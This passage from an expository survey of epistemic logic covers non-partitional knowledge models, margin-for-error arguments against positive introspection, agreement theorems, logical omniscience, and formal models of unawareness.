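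Another example from *Completeness and Complexity* has a relation of the same shape. Fred's wife Harriet tells him that she is visiting her friend Alice, and he forgets. He considers it possible that she said she was visiting her brother Bob. But Harriet had fought with Bob the week before, so Fred would have remembered if she had said that. If he thought about it, he could rule Bob out.

Holmes reasons about silence in the same way, and Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that he first circulated in 1989, states the general rule. An agent who understands how her own information arises can compare the set she has with the sets she would have had at other states. She then rules out every state where her set would have been different, which leaves

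$$\{t : I(t)=I(s)\}.$$

These sets always form a partition. Watson's partition would be $\{a\},\{b\}$, the same as Holmes's. So a relation like Watson's can describe only an agent who does not draw this inference.

Geanakoplos thinks most people are more like Watson than Holmes. They take signals at face value, forget things and ignore unpleasant news. Scientists who detect unexpected gamma rays might investigate and discover that the ozone layer is decaying, but if there were no gamma rays, they might never think to look for them. Similar gaps in knowledge can arise even without carelessness. In mathematics, someone who finds a proof of a proposition knows that it is true, but someone who finds no proof may not know that it is false.

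A more formal argument concerns an agent who knows the theorems of arithmetic and whose knowledge a computer program could list in full. Harvey Lederman's Oxford dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* cites proofs that if such an agent also has negative introspection, her knowledge is inconsistent. The reason is easiest to see if she has positive introspection too. If her knowledge is consistent, then for any sentence $\varphi$, the program will eventually list either $\varphi$ or "I do not know $\varphi$", but not both. We could then decide whether she knows $\varphi$ by running the program until one of them appears. But no program can decide this for every sentence if her knowledge is consistent and includes the theorems of arithmetic.

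Samet argues that an agent with limited capacity violates negative introspection. Suppose that propositions can be arbitrarily complex, that an agent can know only those below some limit, and that "she does not know $\varphi$" is at least as complex as $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is above the limit, she does not know it, and she cannot know that she does not know it. Positive introspection can still hold if "she knows that she knows $\varphi$" is no more complex than "she knows $\varphi$". The argument depends on treating propositions as separate objects with their own complexity, which we cannot do when knowledge applies to sets of states.

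### Watson with the wrong prior

Someone who prefers partitions can still describe Watson's behaviour with one. Geanakoplos does this by listing Watson's signal and the facts separately, which gives four combinations. Watson's partition then has one cell for "barking" and one for "nothing noticed", and his mistake is in his prior instead.

| Watson's signal | Facts | Weight in Watson's prior | Correct weight |
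|---|---|---|---|
| Barking | Intruder | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Barking | No intruder | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing noticed | Intruder | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing noticed | No intruder | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The weights in Watson's prior add up to more than 1, but only their ratios matter for his posteriors. He makes the same decisions as an agent with a partition who thinks that the dog may well be silent during a break-in. We can construct an equivalent agent with a partition for any relation in which the original agent always considers some state possible. According to Geanakoplos, the advantage of models without partitions is that they explain where the wrong prior comes from.

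### Margins for error

Positive introspection, which philosophers call the *KK principle*, faces a separate objection from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. It concerns knowledge from imperfect senses. Suppose that a tree's height is a whole number of metres from 0 to 10, and that someone judging by eye cannot tell apart heights that differ by one metre. The tree is actually 6 metres high. Williamson's argument then has five premises:

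1. *Inexact knowledge.* She knows that the tree is at most 9 metres high.
2. *Margin for error.* If she knows that the tree is at most $k$ metres high, for any $k$ below 10, then it is at most $k-1$ metres high. If it were exactly $k$ metres high, she could not rule out $k+1$.
3. *Knowledge of the margin.* She knows premise 2.
4. *Deduction.* She knows whatever follows from what she knows.
5. *Positive introspection.* If she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

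By premises 1 and 5, she knows that she knows that the tree is at most 9 metres high. Premises 3 and 4 then let her conclude that it is at most 8. Repeating the argument gives 7, then 6, then 5. But the tree is 6 metres high, so she cannot know that it is at most 5. One of the premises must be false, and Williamson rejects positive introspection.

We can model this by letting $I(h)$ contain $h$ and its neighbours, so that $I(4)=\{3,4,5\}$, $I(0)=\{0,1\}$ and $I(10)=\{9,10\}$. Let $e=\{0,\dots,5\}$ be the event that the tree is at most 5 metres high. Then

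$$K(e)=\{0,\dots,4\},\qquad K(K(e))=\{0,\dots,3\}.$$

If the tree is 4 metres high, she knows that it is at most 5. But for all she knows it is exactly 5, and if it were, she could not rule out 6. So she does not know that she knows it is at most 5. Each further $K$ removes another height from those at which the claim is true, much as each "everyone knows" removed a level in the tank example, although here there is only one agent.

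Premises 1 to 4 are true at height 6 in this model. At every height up to 8, she knows that the tree is at most 9 metres high. The margin principle holds at every height, so she knows it, and by the definition of $K$ she knows every consequence of what she knows. The first four premises are therefore consistent, and the contradiction comes from adding the fifth.

The relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, like living within a mile of someone. It is therefore not Euclidean, so negative introspection fails. At height 5 she does not know $e$, but $K(\neg K(e))=K(\{5,\dots,10\})=\{6,\dots,10\}$, so she does not know that she does not know it. A partition would avoid this only by introducing sharp boundaries. With cells $\{2,3\}$ and $\{4,5\}$, for example, she could tell 3 metres from 4 but not 2 from 3.

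### Rejecting a premise

Most who reply keep positive introspection and look for the mistake elsewhere. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that the agent can use her knowledge of the margin only once. In the story behind the title, a class has two teachers, Aya and Bob. Aya tells the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob tells them that if they know *from what Aya told them* that there will be no quiz on some day, there will be none the day after. The students can conclude that there will be no quiz on Tuesday, but they cannot go on to rule out Wednesday, because what they know about Tuesday comes partly from Bob.

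Cohen thinks the same is true of the margin for error, which describes what someone can learn by looking. In the tree example, she learns "at most 9" by looking, but she gets "at most 8" by combining what she sees with her knowledge of the margin. Premise 2 does not apply to this mixed knowledge, just as it would not apply if someone with a tape measure had told her the height.

Williamson expects margins everywhere because he holds that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Cohen replies that even if all knowledge has some margin, the size of the margin can vary. He allows that someone might construct a new argument with a different margin at each step. Such an argument would fail if the margins shrank too quickly. If they were 1 metre, then half a metre, then a quarter, and so on, they would never add up to 2 metres, and the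 reasoning would not get from 9 metres down to 6.

Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, had already blocked the repetition by distinguishing perceptual knowledge from reflective knowledge. On their view, she knows by reflection that her *perceptual* knowledge has a margin for error. Cohen agrees that this stops the argument, but objects that the students' knowledge comes entirely from testimony, so the distinction does not explain their case. The distinction also multiplies the principles to consider, since two kinds of knowledge already give eight versions of "if she knows it, she knows that she knows it".

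Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, rejects premise 2 as a general rule. Williamson's case for a margin relies on similar situations in which the height is slightly different. But in some cases of inexact knowledge the relevant quantity is the same in all the similar situations, and his argument then gives no reason to expect a margin. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three ways of showing that positive introspection fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and argues that it should hold in them.

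Daniel Greco defends positive introspection by appealing to the usefulness of common knowledge. If $e$ is common knowledge, each person must know that they know it, and so on without end. If two people look at the tree with the margins above, nothing about its height is common knowledge except that it is between 0 and 10 metres. Greco argues that theories of knowledge that rule out common knowledge conflict with our best theories in the social sciences. Lederman replies that common knowledge is a simplifying assumption in those models, and that other explanations fit behaviour better. He imagines the two generals telling their king that they did not attack because they had exchanged only 17 messages. He finds this excuse absurd and thinks the generals could reasonably attack without common knowledge.

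### Knowledge as information held

A defender of partitions can also add the observer's impression to the state. Let a state be a pair $(h,x)$, where $h$ is the tree's height and $x$ is how high it looks, with an error of at most 1 metre. Her impression is a signal, so states with the same $x$ form a cell. For $x=4$ the cell is

$$\{(3,4),\ (4,4),\ (5,4)\}.$$

Her senses are still inexact, but all the S5 principles hold. At $(5,4)$ she knows that the tree is at most 5 metres high, and knows that she knows it. Since the tree is exactly 5 metres high, premise 2 is false at this state.

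Williamson's supporters can answer that she may not know exactly how high the tree looks to her. Her knowledge of her own impressions would then need a margin for error too. The disagreement is therefore about whether agents have exact access to their own information.

In the applications that most interest Fagin and colleagues, a processor's information is its local state, so we can say what information it has without asking what it notices or infers. *Completeness and Complexity* takes it to be reasonably well motivated to treat indistinguishability as an equivalence relation when an agent's information determines what the agent considers possible. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge the philosophers' objections, especially to negative introspection, but they hold that the right notion of knowledge depends on the application, and they keep S5 for the many applications it suits.

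On this reading, some of the counterexamples show people failing to use information they have. Watson's ears are in different states when the dog barks and when it is silent, so he has the information that Holmes uses. Fred's memory is blank after he forgets about Alice, but would not be if Harriet had mentioned Bob. A partition correctly describes what each of them could work out, but a model meant to predict what they will do needs their actual indistinguishability relations.

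Probabilities raise the same issue. An agent with a partition always knows her own posteriors, but Lederman points out that people often do not know at what odds they would bet. He says he is uncertain whether his preferences imply a probability of 1 or slightly less that the 2008 banking crisis happened. If it is 1, he is certain that it happened but not certain that he is certain. If it is less, he is uncertain that it happened but not certain that he is uncertain.

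### Common knowledge without partitions

The lemma about counting steps did not use symmetry or transitivity, so the reachability test for common knowledge still works without them. Tarbush (2013) states the test for arbitrary relations in *Agreeing on decisions*. An event is common knowledge at $s$ if it holds at every state reachable from $s$ in one or more steps. If the agents can be wrong, this is common *belief*, and the event may be false at $s$.

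Steps between states may now go in only one direction. If we combine Holmes's and Watson's steps, we can reach only $a$ from $a$, so when the dog barks it is common knowledge that there was an intruder. From $b$ we can reach both states, so when the dog is silent it is not common knowledge that there was no intruder, although Holmes knows it. The sets of reachable states, $\{a\}$ and $\{a,b\}$, overlap without being equal, so they do not form a partition and cannot be the cells of a meet. The test with self-evident events still works as long as nobody knows anything false.

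### The agreement theorem without partitions

Samet proved in 1990 that agents with a common prior still cannot agree to disagree if we drop negative introspection but keep truth and positive introspection. The proof is short when there are finitely many states, all with positive probability. Let $M$ be the set of states reachable from $s$, and suppose one agent's posterior for $A$ is $q$ throughout $M$.

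1. Group the states of $M$ by what the agent considers possible, so that $t$ and $u$ are in the same group when $I(t)=I(u)$.
2. If $u$ is in $I(t)$, then by transitivity $I(u)$ is either equal to $I(t)$ or strictly smaller. So $I(t)$ consists of $t$'s own group together with whole groups whose sets are smaller.
3. If no set is smaller, $I(t)$ is a single group, and $A$ has probability $q$ in it.
4. Otherwise, $A$ has probability $q$ in the whole of $I(t)$ and, working up from the smallest sets, in each of the other groups in $I(t)$. So it also has probability $q$ in what remains, which is $t$'s own group.
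5. The groups divide up $M$, so $P(A\mid M)=q$. The same argument applies to the other agent, so their posteriors are equal.

For infinite models, Samet assumes that a finite set of propositions generates everything an agent knows at each state.

Step 4 works because we can subtract one equation from another. We cannot do this with inequalities, and bets depend on inequalities. In an example from Geanakoplos, the states $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities $2/7$, $3/7$ and $2/7$. Agent 1 has

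$$I(a)=\{a,b\},\qquad I(b)=\{b\},\qquad I(c)=\{b,c\},$$

which is reflexive and transitive. Agent 2 has no information. They consider a bet in which agent 1 wins £1 at $b$ and loses £1 at $a$ and $c$. At $a$ and $c$, agent 1 gives $b$ probability $3/5$ and expects to gain 20p, and at $b$ she is sure to win. She therefore accepts at every state, although on average she loses about 14p. Agent 2 expects to gain 14p and also accepts. It is common knowledge that both want the bet, which could not happen if they both had partitions. Agent 1 would have done better with no information at all, because she would then have refused.

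Lederman uses the same three sets, with equally likely states, to challenge another result of Aumann's. In 1987 Aumann proved that players with partitions and a common prior, who have common knowledge of the game and of their rationality, play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player could gain on average by replacing one action with another wherever they play it. In Lederman's game, a player with these sets always plays one action because it looks best at every state. That action earns 1 on average, but always playing the other would earn $4/3$.

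### When the other principles fail too

Without positive introspection, the agreement theorem holds only in some cases. It fails, for example, when three states are equally likely, agent 1 has $I(1)=\{1,2\}$ and $I(2)=I(3)=\{2,3\}$, and agent 2 has no information. Agent 1's posterior for the event $\{2\}$ is then $1/2$ at every state and agent 2's is $1/3$, so their disagreement is common knowledge.

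The person looking at the tree lacks positive introspection too, but she cannot agree to disagree in this way. The sets

$$I(1)=\{0,1,2\},\quad I(4)=\{3,4,5\},\quad I(7)=\{6,7,8\},\quad I(10)=\{9,10\}$$

divide up all the heights. If her posterior is $q$ at every height, the probability of the event over all the heights is $q$ too, by the same addition as in Aumann's proof. Geanakoplos generalises this by giving each set $I(s)$ a weight. He requires that, for every self-evident event, the weights of the sets containing a state add up to 1 if the state is inside the event and to 0 if it is outside. If we can always do this without negative weights, and nobody knows anything false, the agents can neither agree to disagree nor commonly know that they are betting against each other.

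Geanakoplos also claimed that agreement is guaranteed when some of the weights are negative, but Lederman found a counterexample. The claim fails because sets that extend outside the event can cancel each other out there, which brings in posteriors from states where they need not equal $q$. Lederman repaired the theorem with a stricter condition called local balancedness.

Agreement can also fail when agents "know" something false. Suppose that the common prior gives probability $1/2$ to Harry taking drugs. Fred's posterior is 0 at both states, because he always rules this out. If Harriet has no information, hers is $1/2$ at both, so they commonly believe that they disagree. Samet showed that positive introspection alone is enough for agreement if every agent always considers at least one state possible and the common prior gives probability zero to the states where someone "knows" something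 false. Here the prior would have to give probability zero to Harry taking drugs, so Harriet's posterior would be 0 too.

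## Logical omniscience and unawareness

Weakening the relation can remove introspection, and even the principle that agents know only truths. But two principles hold for any relation, because they follow from the definition $K(e)=\{s : I(s)\subseteq e\}$ alone. Monotonicity holds because our earlier argument for cells works for any sets $I(s)$, and $K(S)=S$, where $S$ is the set of all states, because every $I(s)$ lies inside $S$. An agent therefore knows every consequence of what she knows, and everything that is true at all states. She also knows what follows from separate premises combined. If she knows $e$ and knows "if $e$ then $f$", then $I(s)$ lies inside both $e$ and $\neg e\cup f$, and so inside $f$.

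Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats it as a family of principles, including the principle that an agent who knows a sentence also knows every logically equivalent one. This principle is the hardest to avoid because, as Halpern pointed out, no operator on events can distinguish between two descriptions of the same event.

### Having the information and working it out

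If only children 1 and 3 are muddy, child 1 in the model knows after the first round of "No" answers that she is muddy. But Fagin and colleagues point out that a child who is not very bright might fail to work this out, and would then answer "No" again. If child 3 makes the same mistake, child 2 will wrongly conclude that all three are muddy.

Defenders of the model read "she knows $e$" as "$e$ follows from her information", as we did for Watson. On this reading, the slow child does know, and omniscience is harmless, because if $e$ follows from her information, so does everything that follows from $e$.

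The reading is less useful when the difficulty of the reasoning matters. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention codebreakers who cannot factor large numbers. Suppose a state is a pair of secret primes and a spy sees their product. Only one pair has that product, so her cell contains a single state. In the model she therefore knows both primes, so the model cannot explain why a cipher based on those primes is safe.

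### Unawareness

Someone may also fail to know a fact because the possibility has never occurred to him. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about them.

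This suggests a definition that Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1994. An agent is unaware of $e$ if she neither knows $e$ nor knows that she does not know it:

$$U(e)=\neg K(e)\cap\neg K(\neg K(e)).$$

Partitions leave no room for this. By negative introspection, $\neg K(e)\subseteq K(\neg K(e))$, so $U(e)$ is empty for every event.

Watson, who does not notice when the dog is silent, meets this definition when there is no intruder, but he still has knowledge one level further up. At both states he does not know that he does not know that there was an intruder. This event is therefore $S$, so he knows it at both states.

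Dekel and colleagues therefore use a longer story, in which the dog barks at a human intruder and the cat howls at a canine one. Let the states be $h$ for a human intruder, $d$ for a dog and $n$ for nobody. Watson notices barking and howling but not silence, so

$$I(h)=\{h\},\qquad I(d)=\{d\},\qquad I(n)=\{h,d,n\}.$$

At $n$ he does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know it, and so on. If we define unawareness as this lack of knowledge at every level, then $U(\{h\})=\{n\}$. But $U(\{n\})$ is empty, because he never knows $\{n\}$ and always knows that he does not know it. So at $n$ he is unaware of the human intruder but aware that he is unaware of it.

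### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues showed that no choice of relation avoids such results. They allow any operators $K$ and $U$ on events, without assuming that $K$ comes from a relation or defining $U$ in terms of $K$, and require three conditions for every event $e$:

- *Plausibility*: $U(e)\subseteq\neg K(e)\cap\neg K(\neg K(e))$. The 1994 definition becomes a necessary condition for unawareness.
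- *KU introspection*: $K(U(e))=\varnothing$. An agent may know that she is unaware of something, but she never knows that she is unaware of this particular event.
- *AU introspection*: $U(e)\subseteq U(U(e))$. An agent who is unaware of $e$ is also unaware of being unaware of it.

**Theorem (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998).** Suppose the three conditions hold. If $K(S)=S$, then $U(e)=\varnothing$ for every event $e$. If $K$ is monotone, then $U(e)\subseteq\neg K(f)$ for all events $e$ and $f$.

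To prove it, apply AU introspection, then plausibility to the event $U(e)$, then KU introspection:

$$U(e)\subseteq U(U(e))\subseteq\neg K(\neg K(U(e)))=\neg K(S).$$

If $K(S)=S$, the right-hand side is empty. If $K$ is monotone, then $K(f)\subseteq K(S)$, so $\neg K(S)\subseteq\neg K(f)$, and an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

The problem is that many different statements describe the same event $S$. By KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of $e$" is true at every state, so it is one of these statements. Anyone who knows $S$ therefore knows this statement too, which the other two conditions forbid when she is unaware of $e$.

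Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, drops the assumption that $K(S)=S$ and keeps truth and monotonicity. The event $K(\neg K(S))$ is contained in $\neg K(S)$ by truth and in $K(S)$ by monotonicity, so it is empty. Rathke concludes that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The proof establishes only half of this, that she never knows that she fails to know $S$. If she knows $S$ at every state, then $K(K(S))=K(S)=S$, so she also knows that she knows it. Because $K$ is monotone, she knows nothing at any state where she does not know $S$, so dropping the assumption does not produce agents who are unaware of some things and well informed about others.

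Giving up monotonicity as well does allow this. In an example by Dekel and colleagues with state space $S=\{a,b,c\}$, an agent at $c$ knows that the state is $a$ or $c$, but does not know that it is $a$, $b$ or $c$. She is unaware of some events but not others, and she is aware of $S$ without knowing it. Dekel and colleagues think that someone who is aware of a possibility should at least know trivial truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". This requires $\neg U(f)\subseteq K(S)$ for every event $f$, or equivalently $\neg K(S)\subseteq U(f)$. The three conditions give $U(e)\subseteq\neg K(S)$, so $U(e)\subseteq U(f)$, and an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

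### Must the conditions hold at every state?

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but reject the conclusion in their predecessors' title. The theorem assumes the three conditions at every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what someone considers possible. Fritz and Lederman argue that the conditions should fail at some of these. By AU introspection and plausibility, an agent who is unaware of $e$ does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of $e$. To represent this, the model needs a state that she considers possible and at which she knows that she is unaware of $e$, which violates KU introspection.

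We can adapt their three-state counterexample to the story of the dog and the cat by keeping Watson's sets and letting $U(e)=\{h,n\}$ if $e$ contains $h$ but not $d$, and $U(e)=\varnothing$ otherwise. All three conditions hold at $n$, where Watson is unaware of $\{h\}$. At $h$, however, he both knows $\{h\}$ and is unaware of it. The model therefore works for a night without intruders, but not for a night when a man breaks in. The counterexample also depends on the relation not being an equivalence relation. With a partition, plausibility at a single state rules out unawareness there.

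Fritz and Lederman add an impossibility result whose conditions need to hold at only one state. Suppose that an agent who is aware of "not $e$" is aware of $e$, and that an agent who is aware of "$e$ and $f$" is aware of both. If she is aware of some event $e$, then she is aware of $S$, because $e=e\cap S$, and hence of its complement $\varnothing$. But $\varnothing=\varnothing\cap f$ for any $f$, so she is aware of every event.

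They respond by rejecting the condition on "and" when awareness means either attending to something or having the concepts to think of it. Someone without the concept of a black hole can still think of there being a sheep and no sheep. This is the same event as there being a black hole and no black hole, namely $\varnothing$, so the condition would wrongly imply that they can think of there being a black hole. A third sense of awareness, being able to process a sentence, may satisfy the condition, but it applies to sentences, and different sentences can correspond to the same set of states.

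### Lists of sentences

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a repair for this third sense in 1988. They kept the Kripke structure and added an *awareness function*, which gives each agent a list of sentences at each state. An agent *implicitly* knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every state she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if it is also on her list. The list can be arbitrary, so she can explicitly know $p$ without explicitly knowing the equivalent sentence $(p\wedge q)\vee(p\wedge\neg q)$.

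The drawback of this freedom is that the modeller has to supply the list. Leaving "child 1 is muddy" off the slow child's list represents her failure but doesn't explain it. Much of the literature therefore restricts the lists so that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic sentence in it, and her awareness is the same at every state in her cell.

Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth \$100. A lawsuit would lower their value by \$20, and an innovation would raise it by \$20. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, and a buyer is aware only of the possible innovation. Each event may or may not happen, which gives four states. Neither trader can tell any of them apart, so they have the same partition and the same implicit knowledge. The owner thinks a share is worth \$80 or \$100, and the buyer thinks it is worth \$100 or \$120,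 so both think they cannot lose by trading at \$100.

Under the restriction, agents are still logically omniscient about sentences in their own vocabulary. An agent who explicitly knows $\varphi$ and $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$ is aware of every basic sentence in $\psi$, so she explicitly knows $\psi$. The restricted model fits the man with the driveway, but not a chess player who knows the rules and overlooks a checkmate.

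Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, object that even explicit knowledge credits agents with knowing too much. In their example, two students are asked whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. Both have learned the geometry they need, but one does not think of the exterior angle theorem and so cannot complete the proof. By the 1988 definition, she still knows the answer explicitly, because it follows from her implicit knowledge and the question has made her aware of it.

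They add a second kind of indistinguishability, which links states that differ only in sentences the agent is unaware of. She explicitly knows a sentence only if it is true at every state she can reach by combining both kinds of link. The student cannot tell the true state from one where the missing intermediate result is false, and from there she cannot rule out a state where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she does not know the answer. Kubono and Tojo prove that their language can express everything Fagin and Halpern's can, and more. They deliberately leave out cases like the chess player's, where the search is too long.

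### Impossible worlds and algorithms

Veikko Rantala proposed another approach in 1982, in which agents can consider *impossible worlds*, states at which the laws of logic fail. The modeller lists the sentences that are true at such a state, and the list may include both $p$ and $\neg p$, or neither. If an agent does not recognise a complicated tautology, we add an impossible world where it is false to the states she considers possible. "And", "or" and "not" have their usual meaning only at the ordinary states.

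In *algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced in 1994, an agent knows $\varphi$ if her algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it. It may also answer "No" or "?". A spy who tries possible divisors for an hour and then gives up will answer "?" for a large enough product, so she does not know its prime factors. This explains her ignorance, but the modeller has to specify how she computes, and her answers may be wrong unless we require the algorithm to be *sound*, meaning that its "Yes" and "No" answers are correct. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that sound algorithms are a special case of awareness functions, and that the logic cannot distinguish "No" from "?", since both mean only that the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge.

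Halpern and Pucella show that, for any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each of these approaches has a model in which those facts hold and the agent knows exactly those sentences. No law of knowledge is therefore valid, and the valid sentences are just those of propositional logic with each "$K\varphi$" treated as a new basic sentence. This result requires allowing models in which the agent considers no ordinary state possible. If the true state must always be among those she considers possible, then for both unrestricted awareness functions and impossible worlds the only law of knowledge is that whatever she knows is true, so positive and negative introspection fail along with omniscience.

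Awareness functions and impossible worlds differ in how they assign probabilities. With an awareness function, the probabilities still come from sets of ordinary states, so two logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability, even if the agent does not see that they are equivalent. Impossible worlds can give them different probabilities, but then the probabilities of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ need not add up to 1, and the only remaining constraint is that each lies between 0 and 1.

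### Linked state spaces

Economists have mostly wanted to model unawareness without other failures of reasoning. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper replace the single set of states with several, one for each vocabulary, and link each state to its descriptions in the poorer vocabularies.

The firm example has four spaces. The space that covers both the lawsuit and the innovation has four states, the two that cover only one of them have two states each, and the space that covers neither has one. At every state of the four-state space, the owner considers possible the two states of the lawsuit space, where "there is an innovation" is neither true nor false. At those two states, the buyer considers possible only the single state of the space that covers neither. The owner therefore knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

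The impossibility proof now fails at its last step. An event can be false only at states whose vocabulary can express it, so "she does not know that she is unaware of $e$" holds only at the states that can express $e$. An agent who is unaware of $e$ considers possible only states that cannot express $e$, so she does not know this event. The model needs a third truth value, *undefined*, and its number of spaces doubles with each new basic sentence. Agents are still omniscient within their own vocabulary.

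In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo show that this model and the restricted awareness functions are essentially equivalent for sentences about what agents know. To turn an awareness function into linked spaces, they make a copy of every state for each vocabulary. If a copy's vocabulary covers a sentence, the sentence is true there exactly when it is true at the original state, with "knows" read as "explicitly knows". The two approaches then have the same valid sentences, provided that we count a sentence as valid in the linked spaces if it is never false. If we require it to be true everywhere, even "$p$ or not $p$" fails, because some spaces have vocabularies without $p$. Halpern and Rêgo also give axioms for this stricter notion, using a special implication. Adding an axiom that rules out the third truth value gives S5 again.

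The 1994 definition of unawareness also works again when applied to explicit knowledge. Suppose an agent with a partition is aware of $\varphi$ but does not know it. By negative introspection, she implicitly knows that she does not know it. The sentence "she does not know $\varphi$" has the same basic sentences as $\varphi$, so she is aware of it too and therefore knows it explicitly. Under the restriction on lists, then, she is unaware of $\varphi$ exactly when she neither explicitly knows it nor explicitly knows that she does not.

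These languages cannot express "agent 1 knows that there is something of which she is unaware". Halpern and Rêgo say that reasoning about unknown facts matters in some games, and that expressing it requires sentences beginning with "there is a fact such that". Fritz and Lederman can add such sentences easily, because in their models facts are sets of states. In one example with states 1 to 4, an agent considers every state possible at state 1, and only the true state possible at the others. At state 1 she is aware only of the events that contain all or none of 2, 3 and 4. At state 2 she is also aware of the events that separate 2 from both 3 and 4, and similarly at states 3 and 4. At every state she is unaware of some event, so at state 1 she knows that there is an event of which she is unaware. But she is aware of each of the events she is unaware of at state 1 in at least one of the other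 states, so at state 1 she cannot know of any particular event that she is unaware of it.
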